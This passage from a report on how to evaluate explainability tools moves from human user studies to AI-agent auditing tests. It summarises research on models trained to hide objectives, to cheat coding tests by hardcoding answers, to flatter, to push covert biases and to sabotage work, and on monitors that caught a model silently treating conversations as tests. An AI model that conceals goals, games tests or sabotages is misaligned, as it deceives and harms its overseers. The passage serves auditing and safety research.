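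Participants' expertise can also make a test fail. For *Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models*, Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues (2024) visited 14 control-room operators at a paper pulp plant and a mine. The operators used a dashboard that forecast how the industrial process would develop and showed which sensors had influenced the forecast. In a forward simulation test, the researchers covered the forecast with a piece of paper and asked the operators to predict it from the explanations.

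Only four did so. The others read their usual sensors and predicted where the process was heading, as they do every day. An operator could therefore predict the forecast correctly while ignoring the explanation. Brorsson and colleagues recommend including cases where the model's forecast is wrong. Someone who predicts the process instead of the model will get those cases wrong.

All eight operators from the mine had trouble finding the information they needed. It took several follow-up questions to discover that the dashboard left out sensors they normally relied on. A score would have shown only that they did badly, and participants without their experience might not have known anything was missing.

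### What testing everyone would cost

An experiment that compares people with and without a tool needs enough participants to tell a real benefit from chance. Researchers often plan for a medium effect, a difference of half a standard deviation. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each arm is about

$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{0.5^2}\approx 63$$

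The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. A small correction for estimating the standard deviation brings the number to 64 people per arm. Five groups with two arms each would need 640 people. At $25 per person, the rate in the 2024 experiment on satisficing, payments would total $16,000.

This would test whether the tool helps each group, but not the premise that it helps some groups more than others. To detect a difference of half a standard deviation between the benefits to two groups, researchers would need about twice as many people in each arm as they would to detect a benefit of that size in one group, because the estimates for both groups are uncertain.

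For a large company, $16,000 is not much money, but finding the participants is harder. Naqvi and colleagues ended up with 23 usable participants, all data scientists, after discarding a whole round of recruitment. There may not be enough specialists with rarer skills. The three fraud analysts were the only ones available for the work that Amarasinghe and colleagues wanted to study.

Amarasinghe and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning orders, not people, to conditions. With hundreds of orders in each condition, they could measure fairly well how these three analysts worked. That may be all the retailer needs to know, but it reveals little about analysts elsewhere. The design suits small specialist teams that handle many similar cases, but not a data scientist who approves one model a year.

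### Choosing whom to test

Nobody can run a large experiment with every group, so one option is to choose groups by the harm a misreading would cause. That harm depends on how many people the mistake affects, how badly, and whether anyone is likely to catch it. At the bank, a data scientist who approves the spike at 38 affects every later applicant. A loan officer's misreading affects one applicant at a time, but a misleading plot could lead every officer to make the same mistake. An applicant who misunderstands an explanation may waste months improving the wrong thing, and nobody at the bank would notice.

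Another option is to test the tool with the groups whose goals differ most from those of people already tested. After a study with data scientists, a study with loan officers would probably add more than one with machine-learning engineers, because loan officers have to make decisions about people and cannot change the model.

A weakness of both options is that someone has to guess in advance who will misread what. Developers guess badly, as the missing sensors and the faulty radar plot show. They also have reasons to overlook groups that are hard to reach or don't pay for the product, such as loan applicants. Requiring testing with every group has the advantage that developers can't choose whom to leave out.

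Small studies are a sensible compromise. Researchers can watch three to six people from each group work on realistic cases and ask them questions as they go. This will reveal many of the common problems, but not whether the tool improves decisions. Researchers can then reserve large experiments for groups where the small studies found dangerous misreadings, or where a mistake would do too much harm to risk. Groups who never see the tool, such as past applicants whose records trained the model, need a different kind of study, perhaps of whether the lender tells them in its notices how it uses their data.

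### When results carry over

Some findings don't need to be checked again with each group. For example, if a plot displays the wrong data, the error affects everyone who sees the same plot.

Misreadings carry over less reliably from one group to another because they depend on what people know. A result is more likely to hold for a group with similar knowledge than for one with the same job title. People without expertise may still be able to read what experts can, and experts may use a tool poorly even if novices can read it. The novices who used SHAP on the *Titanic* data did no worse than the experts on the quiz, but the two groups made different mistakes. HR employees and job seekers scored about the same with FairAware, but far more of the job seekers felt overwhelmed.

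Findings about whether a tool improves decisions are the hardest to transfer, because they also depend on the task, the other information available and how much harm each kind of error does. The two fraud studies involved the same analysts, retailer and explanation methods, but their results for the risk score were opposite. Testing the right people is therefore not enough if the test changes their work. A bank that wants to know whether explanations help its loan officers would learn more from testing a few of them on realistic applications than from a large experiment in which half the applicants default.

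### A legal duty to one group

European law will soon require something close to this for the people who oversee high-risk AI systems. Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, providers must design and supply these systems so that overseers can interpret the output correctly, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, taking into account, for example, the available interpretation tools and methods. Overseers must also be able to disregard or override the output and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

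As of December 2026, this duty does not yet apply. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed it with an amending regulation that entered into force on July 27, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new date as December 2, 2027, for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. These include assessing people's creditworthiness but not detecting financial fraud. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the date for high-risk systems built into products as August 2, 2028.

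Article 14 would protect the loan officer who oversees the bank's model, but it gives the applicant no right to an explanation they can understand. It also doesn't require a study with users, so a provider might try to show compliance with a manual, a SHAP plot and a satisfaction survey. The survey would be weak evidence, because the fraud analysts felt surer of their decisions when they had explanations, even though those decisions were no better.

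## Tests in which AI agents use the tools

Tools for inspecting large language models are hard to test with people because few people know how to use them, and nobody can retake a test after learning the answer. Researchers therefore often give the tool to an AI agent, a language model that can run software and choose its own next step. They measure uplift, or how much better the agent does with the tool than without it. In two large tests from 2026, tools that read a model's internal activity gave little uplift. In one of those tests, raw access to a model barely helped an agent, but the same access helped a lot when a second model assisted the agent in using it.

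### Reading the inside of a language model

A GAM has a labelled curve for every feature. A language model instead turns each token (a word or part of a word) into long lists of unlabelled numbers called activations. Three kinds of tool try to make these numbers readable:

- *Sparse autoencoders* break an activation down into a few active features from a large learned list, each with a short description of what it seems to represent.
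- *Activation oracles* are language models that answer questions in plain English about another model's activations.
- *Natural-language autoencoders* write a description of an activation, which a second model uses to reconstruct the original numbers.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the third kind. Training rewards the two models for accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward readable or true descriptions, although the researchers found that the descriptions became more informative during training.

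The benchmark scores for these tools also have familiar weaknesses. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 studies, warns that a feature with a sensible description may not be one that the model uses or that helps anyone do a task. Some common interpretability scores are about as high for a model with randomized internals as for a properly trained one. An uplift test instead checks whether the tool helps its user reach a correct answer.

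### A game that people played first

Many uplift tests are auditing games, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden flaw and other teams try to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues ran such a game with human teams. Their model aimed to score well in training, even when this meant not doing what people wanted, and they trained it not to reveal this aim. Three of the four teams found the aim, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

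With only four teams, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 19% to 99%. Repeating the game would be hard. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) points out that auditors differ in skill and cannot replay a game once they know the answer, and that recruiting enough experts for meaningful statistics is close to impossible.

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, gave the same challenge to an agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools. A single agent succeeded in 13% of attempts, and it often failed because it stuck with an early idea. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

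People seem to have done better, but a team of researchers isn't closely comparable to a single agent. The agents' results may also overstate their ability, because Anthropic had used this game to develop them. The company warns that its agents sometimes fail in ways that people wouldn't, such as losing track of a long investigation, so a tool that helps an agent may not help a human auditor.

Anthropic found that interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were key to winning. But the test covered only one model with one hidden aim, and another model might require different tools.

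### Fifty-six models with planted behaviors

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to test tools on a wider range of models. They made copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and gave each copy one of 14 behaviors. Some, such as flattery, show up in almost any conversation, while others, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, show up only on certain topics.

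The researchers planted each behavior in two ways, with example conversations that showed it and with 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to admit to the behavior, one of which worked better. Combining the 14 behaviors with the two ways of planting them and the two ways of preventing admissions produced 56 models.

The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to give ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran this test 16 times for each combination of model and configuration, for a total of 11,648 runs.

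| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Runs that found the behavior |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling, in raw form | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | 51.6% |
| User sampling with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |

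The three basic methods in the table work because a language model continues whatever text it gets. In text completion, the agent gives the model plain text without the usual chat format. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of the assistant's reply. In prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the reply and the model continues it. Steering changes the model's activations directly, here in a direction that the researchers had associated with honest answers.

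An agent counted as successful even if it made one right guess and nine wrong ones. A person given those ten guesses would still have to work out which one was right.

Tools that read or changed activations gave mixed results. On models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against admissions, the five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Over all 56 models, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Honesty steering accounted for much of the losses. By a rough calculation from the published averages, the other four tools together did about three percentage points better than chat alone.

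Some individual results were more impressive. One model criticized AI regulation whenever a specific law came up. The agent discovered this in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder had shown features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. The agent succeeded more often with other tools, discovering the behavior in 14 runs with an activation oracle and in 15 with each of two helper-model tools. The researchers had used this model, along with 11 others, to refine their tools, so these results may overstate how well the tools work on a new model.

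The hardest models were trained on example conversations and had the stronger training against admissions. Nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone on these models, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. A researcher who had tested the tools only on the easiest models would have recommended several that make no difference, or make results worse, on harder ones.

### Why good evidence did not help

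Some tools did well when the researchers checked only whether the tools' output contained useful information about the hidden behavior, but the agent often failed to find the behavior using those same tools. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

Agents under-used the tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered raw text completion, the agent never tried it. When agents could prefill the start of the model's response, they often wrote an opening that the model would probably have produced anyway, which defeats the purpose of prefilling, to make the model start somewhere unusual.

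Noise also distracted agents from better strategies. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with only chat. Half of them used those questions to follow up Petri's ideas, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself, which the other agents almost never asked about. As a result, agents with the summaries found the animal-welfare behavior in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 of 64 for agents with only chat. But Petri helped agents find another behavior, agreeing with users who are wrong, in 41 runs instead of 17.

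The noise from honesty steering was more misleading, because the steered models' answers often included false admissions of faults. The agent saw that steering had changed the answer and investigated the false admission.

Finally, agents sometimes saw the right evidence but didn't form the right hypothesis. One model cheated at programming by writing the expected test answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code. Another model became steadily more excited as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for flattery.

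The data scientist P9 made a similar mistake with the spike at 38. A benchmark that scores only a tool's output cannot detect such mistakes, because the user makes them after receiving the evidence.

### Is the helper model a usability improvement?

The helper model changed the results more than anything else in AuditBench. The agent could describe what it was looking for, and the helper wrote a varied set of prompts, ran them all and returned the answers. This raised success from about 35% to 52–58%, although the basic method of questioning the model was the same.

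One possible explanation is that the raw tools were powerful enough but hard to use, so the agent didn't try them or used them badly until the helper removed that obstacle. The under-use described above supports this explanation, and user sampling is a good example. One model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. With the helper, the agent obtained invented user messages that mentioned working at Anthropic, compared how the model treated people from different companies, and found the favoritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the researchers had planted it.

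But the helper also added computation. The limit of 25,000 tokens counted only what the agent wrote, so the agent could receive a large batch of answers while using little of its budget. The helper also suggested what to ask. An agent with the raw tool and a much larger budget might have done just as well.

A fairer comparison would let both versions send the model the same number of prompts and use the same total computation. Researchers could also give the raw-tool agent a fixed list of varied prompts, to separate the benefit of seeing more answers from the benefit of having a second model choose the prompts.

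The results also depended on how the researchers planted the behaviors. Text completion with the helper succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of models trained on documents. A model trained on documents about its own behavior may well produce similar text when asked to continue a plain document. On models trained with conversations, all three helper tools brought modest gains, which largely disappeared when the models also had the stronger training against admitting their behaviors.

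Under the ISO definition, the tool and its helper together were more effective for this user. Whether they were also more efficient depends on the extra computation. The result is useful to a developer deciding what to build, since users of a tool with a helper benefit from both the convenience and the computation. It is weaker evidence that the raw tools failed only because of a poor interface.

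### Predicting how natural behavior will change

Planted behaviors give researchers a known answer, but training a model to have one odd habit may leave unusually clear traces in its activations. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested tools on behaviors that nobody had planted. Their system, CHIVE, runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and looks for surprising responses. An AI investigator then edits the prompt to see which edits change the behavior.

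In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short animation script. The script contained a function with two inputs, named "max" and "min", that returned a random number. For inputs of 10 and 2, the correct range was 2 to 11, but Gemma gave it as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made this mistake in only one of 30 responses. The mistake was apparently due to the original names.

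Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into yes-or-no questions. An agent read the original conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behavior. The right answer was yes if the edit had changed the behavior's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and no if the change was 15 points or less. Edits with little effect were hard to rule out because the investigator had thought each one promising enough to test.

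In this version of forward simulation, an agent makes the predictions instead of a person. One agent saw only the conversation and the edit, while others could also make up to five calls to a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a natural-language autoencoder. None of the three tools improved the predictions for either model tested.

To get the tools to work, Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with agents from three companies, varied how much the agents could look up, and had another AI model try to improve the instructions overnight. None of these changes produced any uplift. The result is more convincing because the team had little reason to want it. Karvonen had led the work on activation oracles, and several co-authors had helped create natural-language autoencoders.

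The agents read the tools' output and sometimes changed their answers because of it. In some cases the output revealed a useful fact, such as an association the model had memorized. In others it missed important information or misled the agent, and the helpful and harmful effects canceled out.

The output usually mentioned both what the edit would change and the behavior in question, but hardly ever the link between them. When another language model checked the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions, it found an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that did change the behavior. In the random number example, a description could mention a range and the names of the inputs without indicating that renaming the inputs would fix the mistake. A GAM's curves, by contrast, show the effect of such an edit directly.

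CHIVE differs from the earlier auditing games in two ways: its behaviors are natural, and its task is to predict the effect of an edit rather than to find a hidden behavior. It therefore can't show that the tools fail because the behaviors are natural. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that individual neurons, the basic units of a language model, help an auditor find hidden behaviors. As in the earlier games, however, the models had acquired these behaviors through special training, so it is unclear whether the method would work on CHIVE's cases.

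The agents in CHIVE also received a ready-made hypothesis. As Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge, anyone with access to the model could in practice make the edit and see what happened. Thinking of the right edit is often harder, and AuditBench's agents got stuck at a similar point. A tool that suggested good edits could be valuable and still score nothing on this test.

### Which tools Anthropic uses

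AI companies have begun to judge interpretability research by its practical results. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it was moving from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to solving problems directly. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's team has made a similar shift and now concentrates more on work likely to improve safety within about 18 months than on a complete account of how models work.

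Lindsey writes that tools that translate activations into text are proving practical and that Anthropic has begun using them to monitor deployed models. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Anthropic uses them partly because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only what the models write may miss more.

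CHIVE's negative result does not directly contradict this choice. A monitor has to detect that something is present in the activations, which is easier than predicting what an edit would do. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural-language autoencoders in this way before the release of Claude Opus 4.6. The autoencoders' descriptions revealed cases in which the model appeared to treat a conversation as a test without mentioning it, and other methods supported the finding.

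The result matters more for another use Lindsey describes, investigating why a model misbehaved. Such an investigation often has to establish which part of the situation led to the behavior, and CHIVE's questions are similar. An investigator who relies only on the descriptions may find both the circumstance and the misbehavior in them and assume an untested connection between the two.

### People in the 2026 tests

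Tests with human users of these tools are still rare. *PatchLens* (2026) describes one for people without expertise. It compares two tools that teach how language models generate text, and measures what participants know after using them, how well they judge their own understanding, and what they choose to run when they can write their own prompts. The topics include the difference between a confident model and a correct one. Because participants took the knowledge test only after using a tool, the study can compare the tools but not measure how much each person learned. The study also concerns learners rather than auditors who must decide whether a model is safe.

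Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested an experienced auditor working with an AI agent, but without tools that read activations. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two harmless models for comparison. An automated tester produced about 2,100 conversations, and the auditor had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

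The auditor classified all five correctly. Random guessing would do this only about 3% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation, but the result comes from one person who does this job at Anthropic. The saboteurs also didn't try to hide what they did, which made them much easier to catch than AuditBench's models.

By itself, the automated report exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The tester had found clear evidence against the other two and had usually scored the individual conversations correctly, but the software lost that evidence when it combined thousands of results into averages and a summary. The auditor found the evidence by reading the conversations with the highest scores. The researchers would have concluded that the audit misses most saboteurs if they had tested only the agent, and they might not have noticed how poor the summary was if they had tested only the auditor's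 final answers.

### What agents can and cannot stand in for

Agents are good test users when a researcher needs to compare many versions of a tool. AuditBench's 11,648 runs would be impractical with human experts. Every run starts from the same state, so the agent doesn't remember answers from earlier runs, and another laboratory can repeat the test with the same agent.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) gives a small example of how agents can help with design. The researchers collected ten groups of features with similar descriptions. In each group, only one feature would change the model's answer to a certain prompt when suppressed. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features by how likely they were to have this effect. A score of 0 meant it always put the right feature first, and guessing would average 0.5.

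With only the usual example texts for each feature, Claude scored 0.457, barely better than guessing. Adding a list of the words that the feature promotes hardly helped (0.446), but a list of the other features it feeds into improved the score to 0.381. With all three kinds of information, the score was 0.355. The test covered only ten groups, and Anthropic presents the result as preliminary. A developer could still use such a test to choose which displays to try with people, as long as someone then checks that the extra lists don't overwhelm them.

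AuditBench ran each configuration 896 times, but on only 14 behaviors and with one investigator model, Claude Haiku 4.5. More runs make the estimate for that model and those behaviors more precise, but they don't make the result more likely to hold for other behaviors or investigators. Sheshadri and colleagues expect how tools are packaged to matter less as agents improve, so findings about one agent may go out of date quickly.

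Some problems that human users have don't arise in these tests. A fraud analyst may be tired by the five-hundredth order, but an agent doesn't tire over sixteen runs. An agent that reads tool output as text also can't notice a faulty plot the way human users such as the crime analysts can.

Over-trust is harder to compare between agents and people. AuditBench's agents relied too heavily on Petri's summaries. But people may trust a tool because of its reputation, as some data scientists did with SHAP, or because questioning it would make them look ignorant, so a test with agents doesn't show that a remedy would also work for people. A human auditor may also accept a doubtful explanation because a manager is waiting to release the model, a pressure the agents didn't face.

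These gaps matter less when an agent is the intended user. Anthropic already uses agents in real audits, and for that use, a test with an agent on realistic models is close to what Doshi-Velez and Kim called application-grounded evaluation. But if a person decides what to do with the findings, the test should include that person and the report they will read. In the audit that Treutlein and colleagues ran, the report left out the evidence against two of the three saboteurs.
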